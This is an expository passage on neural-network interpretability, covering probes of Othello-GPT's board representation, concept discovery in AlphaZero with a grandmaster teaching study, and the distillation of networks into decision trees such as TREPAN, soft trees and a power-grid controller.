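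An accuracy of 75% is about what a probe would get by recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of each disc at random. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty under either labelling, so such a probe would be right about 76% of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) sets a stricter baseline by predicting each square from which player placed a disc there, ignoring later changes of colour. This baseline is 80% accurate for colour, compared with 74% for the linear probe. For ownership, the baseline is 81% accurate and the linear probe 99%, so the ownership probe must be picking up the effect of captures.

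The new labels also made intervening simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for the desired label to the representation at each layer, with no step-by-step adjustment. When they changed a disc's owner, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as the older method's 0.12. When they erased a disc, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11 with the older method.

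Others have since confirmed the result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes for ownership succeed even on a single-layer transformer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

### How Nanda found the labels

The linear colour probe's failure had at least three possible explanations. The network might not have tracked the discs' colours at all, might have tracked them in a nonlinear form, or might have tracked something else from which colour could be computed. The nonlinear probe and the interventions made the first explanation very unlikely but did not distinguish between the other two. Even if the network recorded every disc's owner perfectly, a linear probe for colour would be right about three-quarters of the time, about as often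 as if the network recorded only which squares were full.

Nanda's blog post describes the search for the better labels. Nanda already suspected that networks mostly store properties as directions, and distrusted a result that needed such powerful tools. Nanda began with two versions of one game that differed only in the last move, so that a certain square was a legal next move in only one of them. Nanda then copied the activations of single neurons from the first version into the second. Copying one neuron in the sixth layer restored 75% of the difference in the network's score for that square.

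Nanda looked at the positions in which this neuron was most active. Two diagonally adjacent squares always held discs of opposite colours, but which one held the black disc alternated from turn to turn. The pattern became consistent once Nanda swapped the colours on every other move, so Nanda trained one probe on Black's turns and another on White's. Both were nearly perfect, and their directions were almost exactly opposite, which is why a single colour probe trained on all the turns had failed. Nanda got the main results in about 20 hours.

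So the clue came from inside the network, but a person had to recognise it and turn it into a label. It probably helped that the right label was close to the wrong one, since ownership follows from colour and turn, which the researchers could already compute for every position. A similar hunch would be much harder to test in a subject where nobody can write a program to produce the labels.

Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They also suggest that whether a representation counts as linear can depend on which quantity it is said to represent. Newton's formula for gravity, for example, uses the square of the distance between two bodies. If a neuron in a model of gravity held that square, one could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance.

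The ownership labels were not the last word either. Separate linear probes for 64 squares and three labels give 192 directions, with nothing to show that two of them concern the same square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, gave each square $s$ one vector $r_s$ and each label $c$ one vector $f_c$, and scored every pairing as

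$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B f_c$$

where the matrix $B$ is a linear function of the representation. This probe was 99% accurate with only 58% as many weights as the separate probes. About 60% of the squares whose vectors lay closest together were neighbours on the board, far more than when the same kind of probe learned from random codes for the positions. The three researchers stop short of claiming that the network itself stores the board in this form, and they acknowledge that one must know beforehand what structure to look for. Sparse autoencoders don't need such a guess, but one of the studies that Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite found only 9 of 180 board features with them.

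### Many local rules

A probe can show that the network represents the board position without showing how the network computes it. An eight-layer transformer cannot update the board one move at a time, as a programmer would, because a game can have up to 60 moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a forum post from 2024, argues that the network uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, though it does not rule out a single compact algorithm alongside them. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved at A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It shifts the representation towards assigning B4, C4 and D4 to that player. This is usually a good guess, but it can be wrong because the move may have captured discs along a different line.

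In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) used distillation to look for such rules systematically. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, at most four questions deep, to predict the neuron's activation from the position, the last move and the discs it had flipped. In the sixth layer, which helps to turn the position into legal moves, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Under a typical rule, a neuron is active when one square is empty, the next square on the diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one after that holds the player's own. This is one of the patterns that make a move legal. The relabelling helped keep the trees simple, because their inputs describe each square by ownership. With colours as inputs, each tree would also have needed whose turn it was as an input, and a separate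 branch for each player.

Singh and colleagues also tested the trees inside the network by replacing the well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas removing those neurons sharply reduced its accuracy. In a finer test, they switched off only the neurons whose trees matched one particular pattern. Outside the central 16 squares, the probability of a move that this pattern made legal fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. This tenfold gap is good evidence that the neurons do what their trees describe. But the move kept at least 1% of its original probability in more than 90% of cases, so the network must have other ways of reaching the same answer.

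Some of those other ways may not be rules of this kind. Singh and colleagues point to *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a 2025 write-up of a bachelor's thesis, which describes circuits that carry changes of ownership across many moves. Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of a shortcut late in the game. From about move 30, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common as the board filled up. The network still used the board, since editing a disc in these late positions changed the predicted moves as expected. It seems to combine the board with simpler cues, perhaps because most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves anyway.

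This later work does not overturn the ownership result, but it limits what one can conclude from it. The network represents nearly the whole board, and its predictions depend on that representation, but this does not show that the network has learned the rules of Othello in the compact form in which people state them. Cao and colleagues also found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58, even though its top choice is almost always legal.

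The network trained on championship games is much less reliable. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and others showing that it may predict a move after one sequence of moves but not after another that leads to the same position. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones leads it to produce mostly invalid games. Yet Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe labeled more than 90% of the squares correctly from this network's representations. A probe can therefore recover most of the board even from a network that treats identical boards differently.

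## AlphaZero: from known chess concepts to new ones

Othello-GPT was trained only to predict legal moves, and people already know which moves are legal. A network that plays better than any person is more likely to have learned something people don't know. AlphaZero, a program built by DeepMind, started from random weights and learned chess entirely by playing against itself. It became stronger than the best human players.

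AlphaZero combines a neural network with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, known as the policy, and a number between −1 and 1 for the expected result, known as the value. The search uses these outputs to explore moves and replies many steps ahead, and AlphaZero plays the move that the search explored most. During training, the network learns to predict how much the search explores each move and the results of the games.

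### Concepts that players already had

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched the network for concepts that chess players would recognise. Many of these came from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written functions that score features such as material (the worth of the pieces on the board), king safety and mobility. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own. Each concept was a function, so a computer could label any number of positions.

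The researchers drew positions from 100,000 human games and trained a linear probe for each concept on 50,000 to 100,000 of those positions. A penalty on the weights pushed most of them to zero, so each probe relied on relatively few activations. They repeated this for every layer and for copies of the network saved at different points in a million-step training run. The resulting grid of scores for each concept showed at which layer and stage of training a weighted sum of activations could recover it. Scores from the raw input and the untrained network served as baselines. Probes trained on random labels scored zero everywhere.

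Probes scored poorly on many concepts until about 32,000 training steps, then improved quickly. In the trained network, scores typically rose over the first ten of its twenty blocks and then levelled off. By the end, probes could read many of the concepts with high though imperfect accuracy. For one concept, whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, accuracy kept rising through the whole network. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that the network looks ahead to some extent.

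As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's scores for threats and for material became harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers. The researchers also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. In 12 of these, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore such captures because its search goes deeper while pieces are being traded. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through a trade, so its network has to account for the capture. If this explanation is right, the probe's scores differed from Stockfish's because AlphaZero's network encoded information that Stockfish's scores left out.

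McGrath and colleagues also did some distillation, though they don't use the word. They fitted a transparent student to the network's value output, using only the difference $d$ between the two players' numbers of each kind of piece:

$$\hat{V} = \tanh\left(w_{\text{pawn}}\,d_{\text{pawn}} + w_{\text{knight}}\,d_{\text{knight}} + w_{\text{bishop}}\,d_{\text{bishop}} + w_{\text{rook}}\,d_{\text{rook}} + w_{\text{queen}}\,d_{\text{queen}} + b\right)$$

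The function tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. Measured in pawns, the weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn. The program arrived at these values on its own, but chess players already knew them.

Neither the probes nor this student could have found an unfamiliar concept, because McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that someone specifies in advance. This limitation may matter, because their grids show that most of the concepts stop becoming more readable halfway through the network, so the later layers are either choosing a move or computing something not on the list. The researchers also broke the activations into components without using labels, but could not explain most of those in later layers.

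Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a similar pattern in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". They may be right, but a low score for familiar concepts doesn't show that unfamiliar ones have replaced them, because the deeper layers may no longer keep the familiar ones in a form that a probe can read.

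### Comparing chosen and rejected lines

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts without naming them first. They define a concept as "a unit of knowledge", meaning information that helps with a task and includes nothing superfluous. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's representations. They wanted to find the ideas behind plans, which take several moves to carry out, so they compared sequences of positions rather than single positions.

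They first looked for positions where such ideas were likely to matter, a process detailed in Schut's thesis. AlphaZero played 1,308 games against itself from a wide range of openings. Two late versions of the program, 75 rating points apart and both stronger than any person, then evaluated the positions. The researchers kept the 3,974 positions in which the two versions chose different moves and, by the stronger version's evaluation, the choice made a difference. If an idea separates the two versions, AlphaZero presumably learned it late. The researchers ran a separate search for a concept from each position.

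In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a tree of possible continuations. One path through the tree is the line that AlphaZero chooses. Others are lines that the search explored less or rated lower. The method looks for something that is more present along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. Let $h_t^{+}$ be the network's representation of the position $t$ moves into the chosen line, and let $h_{t,j}^{-}$ be its counterpart in a rejected line that branches off at move $j$. The concept vector $v$ is the solution to

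$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot h_t^{+} \;\ge\; v\cdot h_{t,j}^{-}\quad\text{for all } t\le T,\ j\le \tilde{T}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the line and $\tilde{T}$ is the latest point at which a rejected line may branch off. The L1 norm $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, and minimising it sets most entries to zero. The method reverses the inequality for plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece. It excludes pairs of lines that are almost equally good, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

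As written, the formula has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible norm. A working version needs a margin, such as requiring the left side to exceed the right by at least 1.

The paper's main example shows what the method is meant to find. White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king, which is weakened on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with the rook (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to c1 (Qc1) to regroup the pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the black king, and the regrouping is slow enough to give Black time to respond, but no other plan keeps White's advantage.

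If the rejected line begins with Rxh5, the first inequality requires the position after Qc1 to score at least as high along $v$ as the position after Rxh5. The second compares the positions one move later, and so on down both lines. Nothing in this procedure refers to queens, kings or sides of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but they added this description themselves and warn that any such label oversimplifies.

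A vector that passes such a test is easy to find. The main layer they studied has 16,384 activations, while a line of 20 moves would yield at most a few hundred inequalities, so some vector will almost always satisfy them all, whether or not there is an idea behind the plan. The vector is only interesting if it also works on positions that weren't used to find it.

In a thesis, Schut applied that test to concepts that people had already labeled. Schut fitted each vector to 80% of the examples and checked the inequalities on the remaining 20%. A random vector would satisfy about half of them. In the main layer, vectors for the presence of particular pieces satisfied 99%, vectors for strategic themes from a collection of chess puzzles satisfied 92%, and vectors for Stockfish's concepts satisfied 76%.

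To test whether such vectors affect play, Schut also mixed a small amount of a theme's vector into the network's representation of a puzzle. The network then chose a correct move more often, and vectors that had done better on unseen examples helped more. This is good evidence that AlphaZero uses the directions the method finds. But people had already named these themes, so the result supports the method more than any particular new concept.

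### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Most of the candidate vectors were of no use because they represented ideas that players already had or applied only to the position they came from. Schut and colleagues first removed the vectors they could not teach to another network.

To do this they needed more examples of each candidate. They ran AlphaZero's search on positions from its own games and kept those in which the same vector separated the chosen line from a rejected one at every move, calling these positions prototypes. As the student, they used the latest checkpoint from AlphaZero's training whose preferred move matched the final network's on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes to reproduce the final network's policy, then measured how often the two networks preferred the same move on the rest. They trained another copy of the student in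 the same way on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

Students learned faster from the prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of them, they agreed with AlphaZero as often as they would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

Students trained on the prototypes of a single concept also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. Prototypes may be good training material in general, perhaps because there is a clear reason for AlphaZero's choice in each of them. If so, learning quickly from a set of prototypes is only weak evidence that they share one particular idea.

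The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network, then counted the independent directions in which the representations of each set varied. In the main layer, there were 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The raw positions varied in slightly more directions in the human games (730, against 728 in AlphaZero's), so the higher count for AlphaZero's games was not just due to more varied positions.

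For each concept vector, the researchers then asked which set of games described it better. They took the $k$ main directions $u_i$ from each set, rebuilt the vector as closely as possible from each, and subtracted one error from the other:

$$\text{novelty}(v) = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\,u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\,u_i^{\text{AlphaZero}}\Big\rVert^2$$

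A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the vector more accurately. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every $k$ tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates after both filters.

The score is objective, but it measures something narrower than novelty to people. It compares what occurs in two collections of games, and grandmasters may well understand an idea that they rarely play. The comparison also probably favours AlphaZero, since the vectors came from positions in its own games. Schut and colleagues recognise that novelty in chess is partly subjective, because a complex new concept will usually be related to several familiar ones. They chose the score to avoid settling such questions by judgement.

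### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all ranked in the top 0.004% of players worldwide. According to the thesis, one had a rating between 2600 and 2700 and the others between 2700 and 2800. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. Each puzzle was a prototype position whose solution was AlphaZero's move.

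In the first phase, the players solved puzzles without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random. They never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to and gave no explanation in words, so the players had to work out the idea from the examples, as chess students do when they practise on puzzles with a common theme.

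| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The changes in the table are calculated from the counts. For the fourth player, the paper reports a gain of 6 points, which would be correct if the count were 7 out of 16 puzzles.

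All four players improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant.

That standard error looks too small. The total gain was 11 puzzles, and two concepts lost at least one each, so the eight that rose must have gained at least 13 in total. The standard error is smallest if those gains were spread as evenly as possible, and even then the usual formula gives about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still evidence of improvement, but much weaker evidence than the published standard error would imply. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions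 would need a larger one.

### What the players may have learned

The study had no control group. No players studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test, and none took a test on a concept they had not studied. The thesis acknowledges this gap. After seeing AlphaZero's answers to a dozen puzzles, a player may notice that the answer tends to be a quiet, odd-looking move, and could then do better on new puzzles without having grasped any particular concept. The first grandmaster went from no correct answers to five, and could have improved either by noticing this pattern or by learning the concept.

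Schut and colleagues reply that top players routinely search for unusual ideas, so a few examples are less likely to change how they look at a position. In the thesis, Schut adds that the players were used to working with chess programs, and that learning to look for the kinds of moves such programs find would be useful anyway. The first reply is reasonable, though nobody has measured how much it matters. The second is true but changes the claim, because a general habit, even one learned from AlphaZero, isn't the concept that the vector stood for.

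The researchers did use a suitable control when they taught the networks, by training some on random positions. The same control for people would need only more grandmasters, or more time from the same ones, but both are scarce. The researchers also gave each player a different selection of concepts so that they could cover more of them, so the results also can't show whether a concept was easy or the player who studied it learned quickly.

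The scoring is also a problem. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the study measured the players' fidelity to AlphaZero, in the sense used earlier for distilled models. AlphaZero is the stronger player and its moves are usually better, but not all of its preferences reflect a real difference between moves. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared its policies in the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening in which many players consider two of Black's replies equally good. In two runs, the policy gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while in the other two it gave the other reply 86% and 89%. In a position like that, a player could disagree with one copy of AlphaZero without making a mistake.

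This is less of a worry for puzzles with only one good plan, as in the Qc1 example. The scores may also understate what the players learned. In the third phase, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but chose another, and the researchers marked those answers wrong. Schut suggests that the players had learned the idea but trusted their old habits more.

### Concepts without descriptions

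The method produces a vector and a set of positions rather than a sentence that one player could pass on to another. Schut and colleagues had to supply the wording themselves, and their most detailed example shows how hard that is.

In one of its two puzzles, it is White's ninth move. A grandmaster chose Be3, which brings the bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5. Black advances a pawn to h6 to attack it, and the bishop then goes to e3. The detour weakens the defence of Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a bad trade by the usual count of 9 points for 6. White is better after this trade with the pawn on h6, but would be losing if the pawn had not advanced.

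In the second puzzle, AlphaZero moves the queen to d2 and prepares to sacrifice a pawn on b4, although White's king is nearby on b1. This gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black. The grandmaster called the queen move useful and the plan to advance the pawn "not natural". The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

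Each plan is easy enough to explain in ordinary chess terms, but it is much less clear what the two have in common beyond a quiet move that prepares an unusual sacrifice. Schut and colleagues concede that the exact link may not be obvious. They point out that players already knew the separate elements but found the combination new, and grandmasters' comments on other puzzles, such as "something new", support this. A distilled equation can be new in the same way, but the equation shows explicitly what the combination is.

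Schut and colleagues tried to get closer to a description of the new concepts by linking them to named ones. Schut compares this to explaining the Dutch word *gezellig*, which has no exact English equivalent, through related words such as "fun" and "warmth". For each new concept, the researchers used a regression to test which named concepts tended to be present in the same positions, and drew a link wherever the relation was statistically significant. The concept in the two puzzles was linked to White's control of space and to recapturing pieces. These links fit the plans in the puzzles, but they also fit a great many other plans. The full graph is too dense to print. It contains 29% of all possible links, so most concepts are linked to many others.

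The assumption that a concept is a single direction may add to the difficulty. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss concepts with a more complicated form, and that one plan may combine several concepts. A vector can also mix properties that tend to occur together. Another chapter of Schut's thesis shows this with artificial pictures of coloured shapes. When red shapes were more often triangles, the concept vectors for "red" and "triangle" became entangled, so the vector for "red" appeared to matter for recognising striped triangles. Schut could see the mixture because the properties in each picture were known, but nobody has a separate label to check the vector for a new chess concept against.

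Sparse autoencoders, which learn many features at once, are one way to separate such mixtures. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) adapted the method from Schut and colleagues' 2023 preprint to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero. Poupart trained an autoencoder on pairs of positions, one from a chosen line and one from a rejected line. Some of its features were meant to capture what the two lines share, and the rest what distinguishes them.

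The separation was weak. A linear probe for whether a position came from a chosen line had an F-score of only 0.57, where 1 is perfect, when it used the features meant to distinguish the lines. It still scored 0.54 with the shared features, which should have been little help. Poupart picked out a few features by hand to interpret and concluded that human judgement cannot be fully replaced at this stage. One of them seems to respond to the protection of pieces and another to threats by rooks, both concepts that chess players already had words for.

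## Decision trees extracted from neural networks

Each step in a decision tree is a written test on a named input, whereas Schut and colleagues' vectors for new chess concepts came without a description in words. Singh and colleagues fitted small trees to single neurons in Othello-GPT. Other researchers have fitted trees to whole networks since the 1990s.

### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, a program that builds a decision tree to imitate a neural network. An ordinary tree-building program, such as C4.5, starts with all the training examples at the top. It finds the test that best separates the classes, sends each example down one branch or the other, and repeats this on each branch. With 300 training examples, a node four levels down may receive fewer than 20, and the program must choose its next test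 based on those.

TREPAN avoids the shortage by treating the network as an oracle that can label any input, real or invented. It works as follows:

1. The network labels all the training examples, as in any distillation.
2. If fewer than 1,000 examples reach a node, TREPAN generates more. It draws each input's value at random, with roughly the frequencies found in the training data, subject to the tests on the path down to that node. The network labels these examples too.
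3. TREPAN finds the single test that best separates the network's answers. It then tries to improve the test by adding conditions, which gives an "m-of-n" test. An input passes the test "2 of {a, not b, c}", for example, if it meets at least two of the three conditions.
4. TREPAN next expands the node where the tree has most to gain, which is the node with the highest value of

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times \left(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\right)$$

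Reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at node $n$, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node with a reach of 40% and a fidelity of 90% scores 0.4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.04, so it is split before a node with a reach of 5% and a fidelity of 50%, which scores 0.025. A branch ends when it is very probable that the network gives the same answer for almost all the inputs that reach it. The whole tree stops growing at 15 tests.

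Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where gene copying begins), recognising DNA that codes for protein, and predicting US Congress members' parties from their votes. The table gives accuracy and fidelity on held-out examples, in percent, and the average number of tests per tree.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests, C4.5 | Tests, TREPAN |
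|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoter task. The network had evidently found something in the data that C4.5 missed, and the extracted trees kept some of it. But the tasks favoured TREPAN. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996), a thesis on the same program, explains that they were chosen because networks did better on them than trees did, since otherwise there is little point in extracting a tree.

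Counting tests also makes TREPAN's trees look simpler than they are, because an m-of-n test with 20 conditions counts as one test. TREPAN's promoter trees average 23.8 conditions and C4.5's average 11.2, though TREPAN's protein-coding trees are still much smaller than C4.5's (36.0 conditions against 155.0).

One of the protein-coding trees in Craven's thesis has only two tests. The first requires at least 11 of 13 conditions about which codons (three-letter words of DNA) are present or absent, and the second requires at least 14 of 28. There are about 40 million ways to choose 14 conditions out of 28, so a reader can apply the test but can hardly grasp what it picks out. Three of the 13 conditions in the first test are the absence of TAA, TAG and TGA, the stop codons, which mark the end of a protein. A stretch of DNA that contains one of them can still pass, and the test gives these three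 conditions no more weight than the other ten, so a reader who didn't already know about stop codons would not discover them from this tree.

A more informative tree in the thesis imitates a network that controlled the elevators in a simulated ten-storey building better than the best hand-written methods. The tree has four tests and chose the same action as the network, stopping or continuing, in 89.4% of states. Following all its branches shows that a car going up never stops for passengers waiting on the second to ninth floors. This makes sense, because all the passengers in the network's training were travelling down. Most of the disagreements came in states where the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally, so the tree seems to have captured the network's clear decisions.

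### Soft decision trees

Trees that test one input at a time do not suit images, because no single pixel distinguishes a 3 from an 8. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, let every node look at the whole image. Node $i$ has a filter $w_i$, with one weight for each pixel, and a constant $b_i$. An image $x$ goes to the right with probability

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\left(\beta\,(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\right)$$

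where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a larger $\beta$ makes the choice more decisive. The probability $P^{\ell}(x)$ of reaching leaf $\ell$ is the product of the probabilities along its path. Each leaf holds a fixed list $Q^{\ell}$ of probabilities for the ten digits, the same for every image that arrives there.

Because every step is smooth, a program can train all the filters and leaves together, whereas C4.5 and TREPAN fix one test at a time. As Frosst and Hinton describe it in words, training minimises the mismatch between the leaves and a target $T$, weighted by the chance of reaching each leaf:

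$$L(x) = -\sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(x) \sum_{k} T_k \log Q^{\ell}_k$$

(Their printed formula takes a further logarithm, but of a number that is never positive, so it cannot be what they meant.) With ordinary labels, $T_k$ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. For distillation, Frosst and Hinton mixed the true labels with the network's probabilities. If the network gives a badly written 3 a probability of 0.2 of being an 8, the tree learns that the image is a borderline case, which the label "3" alone does not convey. A penalty also discourages nodes from sending almost all images to one side. Its strength halves with each level down the tree, since uneven splits may be appropriate near the bottom.

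On a standard set of handwritten digits, the network classified 99.21% of the test images correctly. A soft tree of depth eight reached at most 94.45% when it learned from the true labels and 96.76% when it learned from the mixture, so distillation closed about half of the gap. Frosst and Hinton do not report fidelity, but the accuracies imply that the network and the distilled tree disagree on between 2.45% and 4.03% of the images, so fidelity lies between about 96% and 97.6%.

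It is less clear that the filters amount to a description. To classify an image, Frosst and Hinton take the most probable leaf and offer the eight filters on its path as the explanation. (Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but the explanation would then involve every filter in the tree.) Each image has 784 pixels, so the eight filters contain 6,272 weights. Some filters make sense when printed as pictures. In a smaller tree, one node only had to separate 3s from 8s, and its filter tested for ink in the two places where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8, which one can put into words and check. A filter near the top has to separate several digits from several others, and there is no reason to expect a short description of how it does so. Like the direction a linear probe finds, it is a weighted sum of many inputs and needs interpreting in the same way.

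Frosst and Hinton also trained a decision tree by distilling a network that predicts who will win a game of Connect Four. The tree was right 80.60% of the time, compared with 78.63% without distillation. Its first filter separated games with pieces on the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre, and Frosst and Hinton suggest that these are two distinct types of game. That observation may be true and useful, but it leaves out who wins either type. Frosst and Hinton also stress that the tree works in a completely different way from the network, so the filter doesn't show that the network made the same distinction.

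### A tree for controlling a power grid

A recent example shows how much a tree can omit about its teacher network and still work well. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network by trial and error to manage a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. When a line comes close to its limit, the network can choose among 219 actions. Most reroute power by changing which busbar (a shared conductor inside a substation) a line, generator or consumer is attached to.

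Dmitruka and Freivalds recorded the network's actions only in states where at least one line was above 85% of its limit, and fitted a decision tree with at most 100 leaves to them. The tree had depth 18 and used all 100 leaves. It matched the network's top choice in 78.3% of test states, and its choice was among the network's top three in 99.9%. They also fitted a random forest of 100 trees, which is far too large to read. They then ran the network, the tree and the forest on 100 new episodes of up to 6,048 steps, or three weeks of simulated time.

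| Controller | Agreement with the network's top choice | Average steps before failure or the end | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | 1,584 | 3 |
| Network | – | 3,884 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 4,728 | 59 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 4,728 | 59 |

The tree and the forest both performed better than the network they were trained to copy, probably because the network had not finished learning and still chose partly at random among actions it rated about equally, while the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. The forest copied the network much less closely than the tree did but performed just as well, so in this case fidelity was a poor guide to performance.

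The upper levels of the tree are easy to read. The first test checks which busbar element 8 is attached to. The largest leaf visible in the top three levels covers 89.6% of the samples and prescribes action 147, which rearranges substation 8. Most of the smaller leaves prescribe action 67, which rearranges substation 3. The tree therefore mostly prescribes two rearrangements, and the choice between them depends mainly on how the substations are already connected. An engineer could check this advice, which would be hard to do with the network.

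The summary is rough, though. The network chose action 147 about 2,700 times in the recorded data and action 67 about 1,540 times, so action 147 made up at most 64% of its choices. A leaf that covers 89.6% of the samples and always outputs action 147 must therefore differ from the recorded action in more than a quarter of them. Some of this mismatch is noise, because Dmitruka and Freivalds recorded actions drawn at random from the network's probabilities. A one-line rule that always takes action 147 would be a useful comparison, but their only simple baseline is taking no action.

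The tree is also a poor guide to how the network decides. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled each input's values to see how much each controller depended on it. The network relied mostly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mostly on how the substations were connected. Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that operators may find the tree easier to audit because they think in terms of connections, but that its rules may fail when the same connections occur under different electrical conditions. In one episode, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit.

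### Sampling, stability and size

Fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it, and the power-grid tree's 78.3% is for stressed states only. The choice of inputs also affects which tree is extracted. Craven applied TREPAN to a group of networks that diagnosed faults in telephone lines, and found that the generated examples made the tree worse. Fidelity was 89.3% with them and over 95% without them. TREPAN draws each input almost independently of the others, so if the inputs were age and employment status, it could generate a retired ten-year-old. The measurements on a telephone line depend heavily on one another, so many of the generated cases could never occur, and TREPAN used up the tree's tests on classifying them as the networks did. On three of Craven's other tasks, including heart disease and promoters, the generated examples clearly helped.

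Even on a fixed set of inputs, several trees may fit equally well. If two tests at the top of the tree separate the network's answers almost equally well, changing a few examples can reverse the choice between them. Each branch then receives different inputs, so the tests below change too, and two trees with the same fidelity can share almost no tests. *Approximation Trees* (2018) warns that many published trees may therefore reflect the sample more than the structure of the teacher. According to *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022), earlier studies that distilled networks into trees, including Frosst and Hinton's, had not examined this problem.

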